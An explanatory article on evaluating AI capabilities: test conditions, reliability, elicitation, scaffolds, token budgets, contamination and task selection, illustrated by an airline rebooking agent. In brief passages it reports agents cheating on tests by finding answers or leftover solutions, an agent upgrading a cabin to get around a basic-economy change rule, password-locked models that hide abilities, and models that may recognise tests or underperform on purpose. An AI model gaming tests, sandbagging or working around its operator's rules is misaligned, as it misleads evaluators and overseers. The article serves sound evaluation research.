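# How to evaluate what AI systems can do: test conditions, reliability and multi-step tasks

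## What it means to say that a model can do something

Capability evaluation is testing what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Developers test a system before they release it, and companies test one before they give it work. Governments are interested because some abilities, such as breaking into other people's computers, are dangerous. The tests range from exam questions with one right answer to software jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day.

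The question "Can the model do X?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A system may complete a task once and fail the same task later. It may explain the task perfectly but have no means of doing it, or finish only because someone stepped in. Evaluators have to decide before testing which of these cases count as "can", because they can't determine this from the results.

Changing an airline ticket is an ordinary office job. When a customer writes to her airline asking to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday, someone has to find her reservation, read her fare rules, look for a seat, work out the fee, get her agreement, change the record and send a confirmation.

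### The parts of a test

A *model* is the trained network that produces text or actions from its input. To change a reservation, for example, it needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Model and scaffold together make an *agent*, which can take many actions towards a goal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and writes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. The boundary between agents and other systems is not sharp. An older definition counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, which would include a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* agrees with researchers who treat being an agent as a matter of degree.

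A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. The grader has to check the result itself rather than rely on the agent's claim of success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

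The *success rate* is the share of runs that meet the success criterion, on stated tasks under stated conditions. The *test conditions* are everything besides the model that can change the result: prompt, scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts, human help and grader. If an airline's agent makes 100 runs and 82 of them end with the right flight in the database, its success rate is 82%. If the airline then moves the same model to a scaffold that no longer displays the fare rules next to the reservation, it can infer very little about the new agent from the 82%.

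### Four properties that come apart

*Knowledge* is information that the model can state, or that an evaluator can infer from its answers, whether or not the model acts on it. *Capability* is what an agent would achieve if it tried, under stated conditions and at a stated success rate. *Reliability* covers how dependably the agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, how well people can predict its failures, and how bad those failures are. *Autonomy* is how much of a task the agent decides and carries out without human help or approval.

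A model may answer every question about an airline's fare rules correctly and then, inside a scaffold with a booking tool, change the wrong leg of a return trip. It has the knowledge but lacks the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives a human example of a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still seems to know how to ski, and can teach it. Experimenters have recorded gaps between knowing and acting in language models too. The reverse also happens. An agent using a website that greys out every forbidden option may complete the changes without being able to state a single fare rule, because the website enforces the rules. It would probably lose that capability if the airline connected it directly to the database.

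Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 ticket changes, but in several of the other 20 it cancels the ticket outright, and a slight rewording of the request is enough to cause this. A second agent handles only direct domestic flights and passes every other request to the staff with a standard note. It completes 35 of 100. The second agent's capability at the whole job is low, but it is more reliable than the first, because the staff know in advance which requests will come back to them and no customer loses a seat.

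Autonomy, which comes in degrees, also varies separately from capability. An agent that waits for a clerk to pick the flight and approve the change may succeed 95 times in 100 with little autonomy. Another agent may go from the first message to the confirmation email without consulting anyone but book the wrong date, in which case it has a lot of autonomy and no useful capability.

### What "if it tried" can mean

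The definition of capability contains an "if" that philosophers have long debated. On the *conditional analysis* of ability, a person is able to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Hume as a forerunner of this view and notes that even its critics have to explain why it fits so many ordinary cases.

The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts the conditional analysis to machine-learning models by replacing trying with a condition on the model's output. On this analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, settings, surrounding software), its output reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

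In this sense, a model is trying to do a task if its output changes when something that matters to the task changes, and otherwise stays the same. This is a test of behaviour, so it does not require will or inner effort. If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it no longer changes when 23 becomes 24, so the better explanation is that the model is repeating a number. A model whose answers are always one too low, but depend on the numbers and not the phrasing, counts as trying to add and getting it wrong.

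The same check works on the airline's agent. The new booking should change if the request says Friday instead of Thursday, but not if it says "reschedule" instead of "move". An agent that always takes the first flight in the search results will succeed whenever the right flight is listed first, and the Friday request will reveal that it is ignoring the day.

*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024), a paper on the meaning of "able", suggests another way to understand claims about what things can do when they are not agents in the philosophical sense. When people call a lift able to carry three thousand pounds, the person who loads it does the trying. Applied to AI, "the agent can rebook flights" would mean that a person who tries to get a flight rebooked with it will succeed. This reading avoids the question of what it means for a model to try. But it would not distinguish a model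 that refuses to help with a cyberattack from one that doesn't know how to mount one, which seems too serious a flaw for safety testing.

To apply the conditional analysis, an evaluator defines the task and what counts as success, collects many instances of the task, and runs the model on them under several sets of conditions. She then discards the outputs that were not attempts, using a test she chose beforehand. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions.

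Suppose the agent receives 100 requests, declines 40 of them, and completes 54 of the 60 it attempts. Its success rate is 54% over all requests and 90% over attempts. The airline's customers experience the first rate, while the conditional analysis uses the second. Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to lower the number of attempts and leave success per attempt roughly unchanged, which would explain why a clever prompt can bring the harmful behaviour back. But the conditional analysis can't exclude too many requests. If the agent had attempted only 5 requests and completed them all, the resulting 100% would be nearly worthless, because those 5 may have been the easy ones.

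Comparing two models' capabilities with the same prompt can be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and hamper the other. An evaluator should look for the conditions under which each model performs best, then check that the best prompt for each doesn't reveal the answer.

### Objections to the conditional account

In 1968, Keith Lehrer gave the best-known counterexample to the view that being able to do something means you would do it if you chose to. A man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one. A model could be in a similar position. If refusal training were so thorough that no prompt ever produced an attempt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability.

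One repair, which Mandelkern defends with some reservations, is to ask whether there is *any* practically available action such that, if the person tried it, she would do the thing in question. This also covers people who succeed by trying something else. In a lift with crossed wires, the button for the third floor leads to the second, so a passenger can reach the second floor, though not by trying to. But nobody has explained in general what makes an action "practically available". The same problem arises in AI testing with *elicitation*, the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools, scaffold or training to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators have to decide how much elicitation they may use before the result no longer describes the original model. Someone who only has access to the airline's chat window and someone who can retrain the model will reasonably give different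 answers.

Another objection is that a person can try and fail to do something she is able to do. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, yet she surely can make putts like that. Philosophers therefore distinguish *specific* ability, being in a position to do the thing on this occasion, from *general* ability, which a person keeps even when she fails on a particular occasion. In a related response, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Romy Jaster proposes that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to act. This accounts well for the golfer but leaves open how high the proportion must be.

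Something external can also prevent an ability from showing. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, though it would not break if someone struck it. Likewise, if a perfect filter blocks every forbidden booking change, the model may still be able to make such changes while the agent, which includes the filter, cannot. This is manageable for evaluators if they state whether they tested the model or the agent.

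The weakest point in practice is probably the test for trying. It is clear which changes matter in an addition problem, but not in a rebooking with forty separate actions, where a reworded request can lead the agent to the same correct record through different steps. The evaluator then has to compare final results and ignore a lot of harmless variation in the steps. The same behaviour can also have more than one explanation. A memorised answer looks the same as a worked-out one until someone finds a case that distinguishes them, and sometimes that will require examining the network's internal computation.

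### One success or many

Under the conditional analysis, a model can do a task only if it succeeds reliably when it tries. Many evaluators require only that one of several runs succeed. Because of this difference alone, two people can look at the same data and disagree about whether the model can do the task.

Suppose the airline tests an agent on ten requests, running each five times. The numbers of successful runs for the ten requests are 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

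| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests with at least one success in five runs | 8 of 10 |
| Successful runs | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Requests with five successes in five runs | 1 of 10 |

Saying that a model can do a task may mean that it succeeds at least once in several runs or that it succeeds in every run. Evaluators call the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed pass^k. Because of this difference, one evaluator could report that an agent can handle eight requests in ten while another reports one in ten. Both could be correct, and more runs would not reconcile their reports.

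Philosophers have had a similar argument about darts. Suppose Susie, a five-year-old, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Anthony Kenny thought she was not able to hit it even when she did, because ability requires control and her hit was a fluke. Mandelkern thinks she was able to, at least on that throw. He points out that "Susie might be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm" sounds clearly true, with a probability of about 0.1%, whereas the probability would be zero if ability required control. But he also grants that doing something once does not show that a person can do it in general. An evaluator who reports that an agent "can rebook flights" is nearly always making a general claim, so one successful run is not enough to support it, whichever philosopher is right.

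Counting a single success makes sense for some purposes. If a programmer can test five drafts and keep the one that works, the four failures matter little. If the task is to break into a bank, one success may be all the attacker needs. But the airline's customer gets one attempt at her reservation, and she may lose the seat if it fails. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between tools where one success matters and agents where consistency is essential.

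Mandelkern's paper also suggests a way to avoid the dispute. He argues that, by default, the chance that someone is able to do something equals the chance that she does it if she tries. For example, a basketball player might make 10% of her free throws and have a 20% chance of being sent on to take one. She then has a 2% chance of scoring, but a 10% chance of being able to score. Evaluators therefore give readers more information by reporting a model's success rate than by arguing about how high the rate must be for the model to count as able to do the task.

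### Competence, performance and two opposite errors

A measured rate describes a system's behaviour, which can be a misleading guide to its underlying abilities. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the standard terms for this distinction, *competence* and *performance*. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they understand more than their clumsy handling shows. For AI systems, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, prefer to define competence as the computational capacity to meet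 the standard of a task under ideal conditions, which avoids the word "knowledge".

Inferring an ability from a good score is a familiar error, because a model can score well without having the ability. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as treating shared words as a sign that it does. Its scores fell on sentences written to defeat those shortcuts. GPT-4 had memorised much of a well-known collection of questions about cause and effect. The same problem would arise in the airline's test if the agent's training data contained the exact requests the evaluator used.

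Inferring from a bad score that a model lacks an ability is just as much of an error, and Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers on language models guard against it far less. In this error, which they call auxiliary oversight, the evaluator overlooks a factor that caused the failure but is separate from the ability being tested. That factor may be an extra demand in the task. When Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, the models often did worse than when the researchers checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The question tested the ability to make judgements about grammar as well as grammatical ability itself. The factor may also be a limit on computation. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence with "jars" after a few internal processing steps and with the correct "glow sticks" after more steps. Or one process in the network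 may interfere with another. One small network had already formed a general method for a kind of addition, but memorised answers kept its test score down until later training removed them.

All three have counterparts at the airline. The agent may find the right flight but fail because the grader required the date in another format. It may run out of permitted actions one step before the confirmation. Or it may have the new fare policy in its instructions, but an old policy learned in training interferes with applying the new one.

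In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of testing that model, an earlier one, as an agent for a simulated airline. The airline's rules forbade changes to basic economy flights, so the test counted a refusal as the correct response. But the rules allowed customers to change cabin, and passengers in other classes could change flights, so the agent upgraded the customer first and then moved her flight. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic regards it as a better solution for the user, though an airline that meant the restriction seriously would disagree. The failing mark was not evidence that the agent could not rebook a flight. The agent stopped using this workaround when the testers spelled out that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a change. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the most likely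 explanation is a broken task.

This reasoning can excuse any failure, because an advocate can always propose another auxiliary factor. Models once did well on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Whether counting is part of the ability depends on what the claim was meant to cover, and we can't determine that from a score.

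An evaluator can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Firestone recalls the chimpanzee Nim, whose trainers taught him sign language in case only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real inability. Similarly, the evaluator of the airline's agent could relax the date format, raise the limit on actions and run the same requests again. If the agent still fails, it is reasonable to conclude that it can't do the task. If the obstacle will still be there when the agent serves real customers, the airline should want the score with the obstacle in place, regardless of what the agent could do without it.

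### The form of a usable claim

Most of the disagreements above arise because a claim doesn't specify which agent and requests it covers, or how much help and how many attempts the agent gets. A claim can avoid them by stating how often a given agent succeeds at given tasks under given conditions, and how uncertain that rate is.

The airline might report its result as follows. The agent, a named version of the model with a named version of the scaffold, received 200 different requests drawn at random from last month's mail. It had the booking tool, at most 30 actions and one attempt per request, and no human help. A program checked each final reservation against the correct one. The agent succeeded on 164 requests, or 82%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with that result) of about 76% to 87%. If the airline had tried only 20 requests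 and the agent had succeeded on 16, the rate would be similar, at 80%, but the interval would be wider, from about 58% to 92%.

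## Setting and recording the conditions of the test

The airline's 82% applies only under the conditions it reported. Changing any of them can change the score, sometimes by more than replacing the model with its successor. The measurements below are from 2025 and 2026, and newer models have overtaken most of the models tested. These results are a better guide to how much a condition can matter than to current models' scores.

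### Model version and settings

A product name does not identify a model well enough for someone else to repeat the test. Developers may release new versions under an old name, and several companies may sell access to the same version. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, warns that the same model can perform very differently from one provider to another. One provider may accept only shorter inputs, for example, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The guide advises evaluators to run a few tasks first and investigate any large difference from the developer's published score.

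*Temperature* controls how random the choice of each word is. Setting it to zero does not make the output fully repeatable, because the way a provider batches requests can still alter it. *Reasoning effort* controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort generally raises scores and costs more, but scores can stop improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per step, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks there. An evaluator should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, since some failures may be refusals.

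### The prompt

Chat models learn in training to expect certain formatting markers, which users never see, around each message in the prompt. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model may fail dramatically if the evaluator sends raw text without them. With Gemma, a family of open models from Google, even how the evaluator handles the marker that opens the text can change the score a lot.

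Worked examples in the prompt can change the comparison between two models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) covers 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by one task with a plain tool-using scaffold, and by three with worked examples. But a single set of runs could be off by about two tasks by chance, so this is weak evidence for a plausible effect.

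The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators comparing models always score outputs in the same way, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. One way evaluators measure reliability is to reword prompts and see how much the score changes.

### The scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, which require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. A more elaborate one divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 56% of the time in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold.

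That 28-point gap may be partly due to ReAct's different set of web tools. Starace also left out runs that a software fault had stopped, and the gap shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Reasoning was off for every model, though most people would turn it on for hard tasks.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. This was true of the three Claude models on the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder level their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap on that level was only 6 points, so applying one correction to every model would be a mistake.

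Software tests show smaller but still important differences. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that researchers routinely report as real advances. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) moved two leading models from their makers' scaffolds to one whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5.4 fell from 43.5% to 38.0% and Opus 4.7 from 41.9% to 38.9%. The change reversed the two models' ranking, though the difference between them was within the margin of error both times.

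A scaffold built by a model's maker does not always improve the model's results. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. It resampled its data many times, and Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR suggests that this is because people mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

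Equal scores can also hide different results on individual tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on tasks about reproducing research results, yet the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two sets of runs in the same scaffold. But if an airline's agent began failing on different requests after an update, the staff who handle its failures would notice, even if its average score stayed the same.

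The airline should test the one scaffold it will use, but a researcher who wants to rank models should try several, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends. On a scale where 1 means that the ranking of models is consistent across scaffolds, its estimates range from 0.15 for a web-browsing test to 0.85 for a test of reproducing research. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

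### Tools and internet access

A failure is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task if the agent lacked a tool that the task required. When METR read failed runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed access to something the agent did not have. METR had estimated the model's 50% *time horizon* at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Excluding the seven tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this correction highly biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs and would have missed any that helped the model.

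Too much access can inflate a score. An agent with a web browser may look up the answers to a public test, and one with file system access may find a solution that someone left there. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises turning off the internet unless the task needs it and searching the record of each run for cheating. If METR had counted cheating runs as successes, its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been 3 hours 50 minutes. The airline should test on a copy of its booking system and make sure the copy doesn't already contain the corrected reservations.

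### Token and time budget

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, and most tests stop it after a fixed number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised that limit for six models and let them submit more than one answer.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
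| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are averages with a plus-or-minus of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software tests already had large budgets, which may be why more tokens added little, but HealthBench had a small budget and its scores still did not improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* proposes that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code.

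A small token budget limits agents most on long tasks. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. One recent model's 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test that keeps the same small budget will tend to understate progress.

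To see whether a token budget was large enough, an evaluator can plot the share of tasks solved against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. METR worried that its limit was too low for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and raised it from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but the result barely changed. Limits on time and on the number of actions need the same check, since a slow connection to the model can end a run that was going well.

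### Attempts and human help

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the effect of letting an agent submit more than once in a run. The gain ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. For the yes-or-no tasks, they counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. Counting any correct submission would overstate how useful the airline's agent is, because a customer who gets three different new bookings would not benefit from one of them being right.

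On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9.3 points when the agent got no feedback on its answers and 25.2 points when it was told whether each was correct. A person who says only "that's wrong" may therefore help the agent a lot. At the airline, a clerk who tells the agent that it has chosen the wrong Thursday has helped it, even if she leaves the agent to correct the mistake. The evaluator should record every hint, approval and restart, and who or what played the customer. In the τ-bench runs, Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout and was also one of the agents being tested.

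### Elicitation step by step

Evaluators can't try every combination of these conditions, and they have to finish any elicitation before the final test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one way to do this.

The evaluator first divides the tasks into a small *development set*, for trying things out, and a larger *test set*, for the final score. With 260 requests, the airline might put 60 in the development set and leave 200 untouched. It would then run the agent on the 60 in several scaffolds, choose the best scaffold and read the failed runs.

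The right response to a failure depends on its cause. METR (2024) sorts failures into spurious ones, real ones and trade-offs. A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability and has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the end of the customer's message, or the agent may have stopped to wait for an approval when nobody was there to give it. A *real* failure, such as misapplying a complicated fare rule, has no obvious fix. In a *trade-off*, a fix for one group of tasks may harm performance on another. For example, telling the agent to skip its final check would save actions on long requests but cause mistakes on short ones.

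The evaluator fixes all spurious failures and makes an honest effort to fix the rest. METR describes these categories as informed guesses, and the boundaries between them are debatable. It suggests that a failure is probably spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it.

The evaluator then freezes the setup and runs the test set. METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs, and restarts those that stop because of broken equipment. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR's 2024 guidelines still let evaluators fix spurious failures at this stage, but real failures stay in the score.

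Choosing a setup by its score on the test set would inflate the result, because the highest score partly reflects luck. Suppose the airline tries ten prompts on the same 20 requests, and every prompt has an underlying success rate of 70%. Each should succeed on about 14 requests, but if the results are independent, the best of the ten will succeed on about 17 on average, by chance. The airline would then report 85% for a prompt that will achieve about 70% on new requests.

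Test material in the prompt can inflate scores more directly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that the worked examples in τ-bench's official agent overlapped with the test set for the airline tasks. A development score far above the test score is a sign that the setup fits the development tasks too closely.

Evaluators disagree about how many tasks to keep for the final test. METR keeps most of them, while the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, plus a handful for initial exploration. The network adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages. With only 50 requests in the final set, the airline's interval around 82% would widen to about 69% to 90%, so an evaluator with few tasks has reason to prefer METR's division.

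### Typical use, skilled use and the upper bound

The same model can have several correct success rates, because people ask different questions about it.

| Question | Prompt and scaffold | Budget and attempts | Safeguards and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a typical user get? | The product as sold, with ordinary requests | Default limits, first result counts | Safeguards on, no retraining |
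| What does a skilled user get? | The best that careful work on a development set finds | Higher limits, and more attempts if the user can check the results | Safeguards on, no retraining |
| What is the most that anyone could get? | The best that specialists can build | Raised until the score stops improving | Safeguards off, retraining allowed |

The airline mostly needs the typical rate, since its customers will not rewrite their emails to suit the agent. A software company whose engineers work with an agent all day may care more about how well the agent performs for skilled users. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the upper bound, because someone might steal the model and retrain it, and if the model is public, thousands of people will try approaches the evaluator never thought of.

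A model that succeeds at a task under weak elicitation would presumably also succeed under better conditions, so the success is evidence of what the model can do at its best. A failure rules out only the setup that was tested. For example, AISI's simulated network attack The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If testing had stopped at 10 million, every model would have appeared incapable of it.

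The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation would have brought out. Starace cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software test with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, cites METR work in which elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version did.

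### Estimating the remaining gap

Nobody can directly measure the gap between a system's test result and what it could do with the best possible setup, because that would require having that setup. Evaluators instead look for signs that the gap is large. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried OpenAI's own scaffold, which did worse, with an estimated horizon of under an hour. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. To check whether its tasks were hard enough to measure a better agent, METR also combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, so the tasks could have registered a horizon longer than the model's 2 hours 42 minutes. METR notes that 10 hours is much too high an estimate for any real agent, since the composite includes every agent's successes by luck.

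METR also asked the developer, OpenAI, which stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The assurances are useful because OpenAI knows the model better than any outsider, but they are weaker evidence than METR's own runs.

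A safety margin makes the exact size of the gap less important. METR judged that even a horizon approaching 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The true horizon could therefore have been seven times METR's estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and still have been too short. But METR also used this margin to cover six months of further development, so not all of it was available for errors in elicitation.

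Evaluators can test the elicitation procedure. METR suggests asking another team to try to beat the score. It also suggests using a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator's methods fail to uncover an ability she knows is there, she has less reason to trust them on a model whose abilities she doesn't know.

It remains unclear when evaluators should stop trying to improve a model's performance on a test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes enhancing the model about as much as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that further improvement will always be possible, and that going well beyond that level may waste work that could improve safety elsewhere. Even after thorough elicitation, a negative result can be misleading, because the model may recognise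 that it is in a test or underperform on purpose.

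## Choosing tasks and deciding what counts as success

A success rate also depends on which tasks the agent received and how the grader scored them. One airline could report 95% for an agent after testing it on direct domestic flights, while another reports 60% for the same agent because its test included group bookings and missed connections.

### From a claim to a set of tasks

The evaluator first describes the work the claim covers. "Rebooking flights" could mean every request to change a flight, or only emailed requests from customers with a single reservation. She then finds a record of real cases and draws tasks from it at random, as the airline did with last month's mail.

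A random draw may contain too few cases of a rare but important kind. The evaluator can add more if she weights the results for each kind by its share of real requests. Suppose 5% of the airline's requests concern groups, and the airline tests the agent on 100 group requests and 100 others. The agent completes 50 of the group requests and 90 of the others. Its success rate on the test is 70%, but its expected rate on the airline's real requests is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 90% = 88%.

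The evaluator should also list what the sample leaves out. Last month's mail contains no phone calls, and it may contain no requests from a day when a storm cancelled hundreds of flights. The journalist Lee (2026) describes a more general gap in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work often depend on other people, change along the way and end in disagreement about whether they were done well. If the airline keeps only requests with one undisputed answer, it will probably exclude many of the hard ones.

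*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research problems in theoretical physics. The organisers asked experts for problems with unpublished answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. This ruled out important open problems, which they advised contributors to publish instead. They also mostly invited physicists they knew, and some fields supply checkable calculations more readily than others. The resulting score is good evidence of how well an AI system does well-posed calculations that would take a world expert about a day or less, but not of how well it chooses which question to study, which the same physicists regard as a separate skill.

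Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could already solve. Many test builders discard these problems to make their tests harder, but then the score no longer estimates the success rate on the actual work. Suppose the airline's test included only the 18% of requests that its current agent fails, and a new agent completed 40% of those. If the new agent can also do everything the current one can, it would handle about 89% of all requests but score 40% on the test.

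An evaluator who counts linked problems separately may count one mistake several times. GLM 5.3, an open model, solved 21 of the 50 physics problems with web access and 26 without it. Its score with web access was lower largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it into the others.

### Contamination and private tasks

*Contamination* means that a model saw test items during training. Tests built from public material are particularly at risk. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. Both the descriptions and the human fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect training data.

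In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had one model question three others about the benchmark's tasks, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and solution when given only its identifier. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from it.

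GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered a later version of the software adding this parameter. An agent without that memory could have fixed the stated problem and still failed the tests.

One defence is to write new tasks and keep them private. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, did this with a programming test from the company Cognition. But outsiders can't easily inspect private tasks for faults, so they must rely more on the test's maker. Another defence is to keep adding recent tasks. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 theoretical physics problems, is due to receive dated additions from new research, which would let evaluators pick problems that appeared after a model's training.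 Test makers who publish their tasks can put them behind a password or include a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the tasks and remove them from training data.

Remembering background material is different from remembering the answer. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, although many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Using memorised formulas to solve a new problem would be legitimate, since human physicists rely on known formulas too. But some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own solutions, so a few answers may have leaked.

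### Saturation

A test is *saturated* when the best systems succeed so often that their scores no longer show which is better. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is a well-known example. Lee notes that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences among them may be noise. METR's suite of timed tasks was also close to saturation by early 2026.

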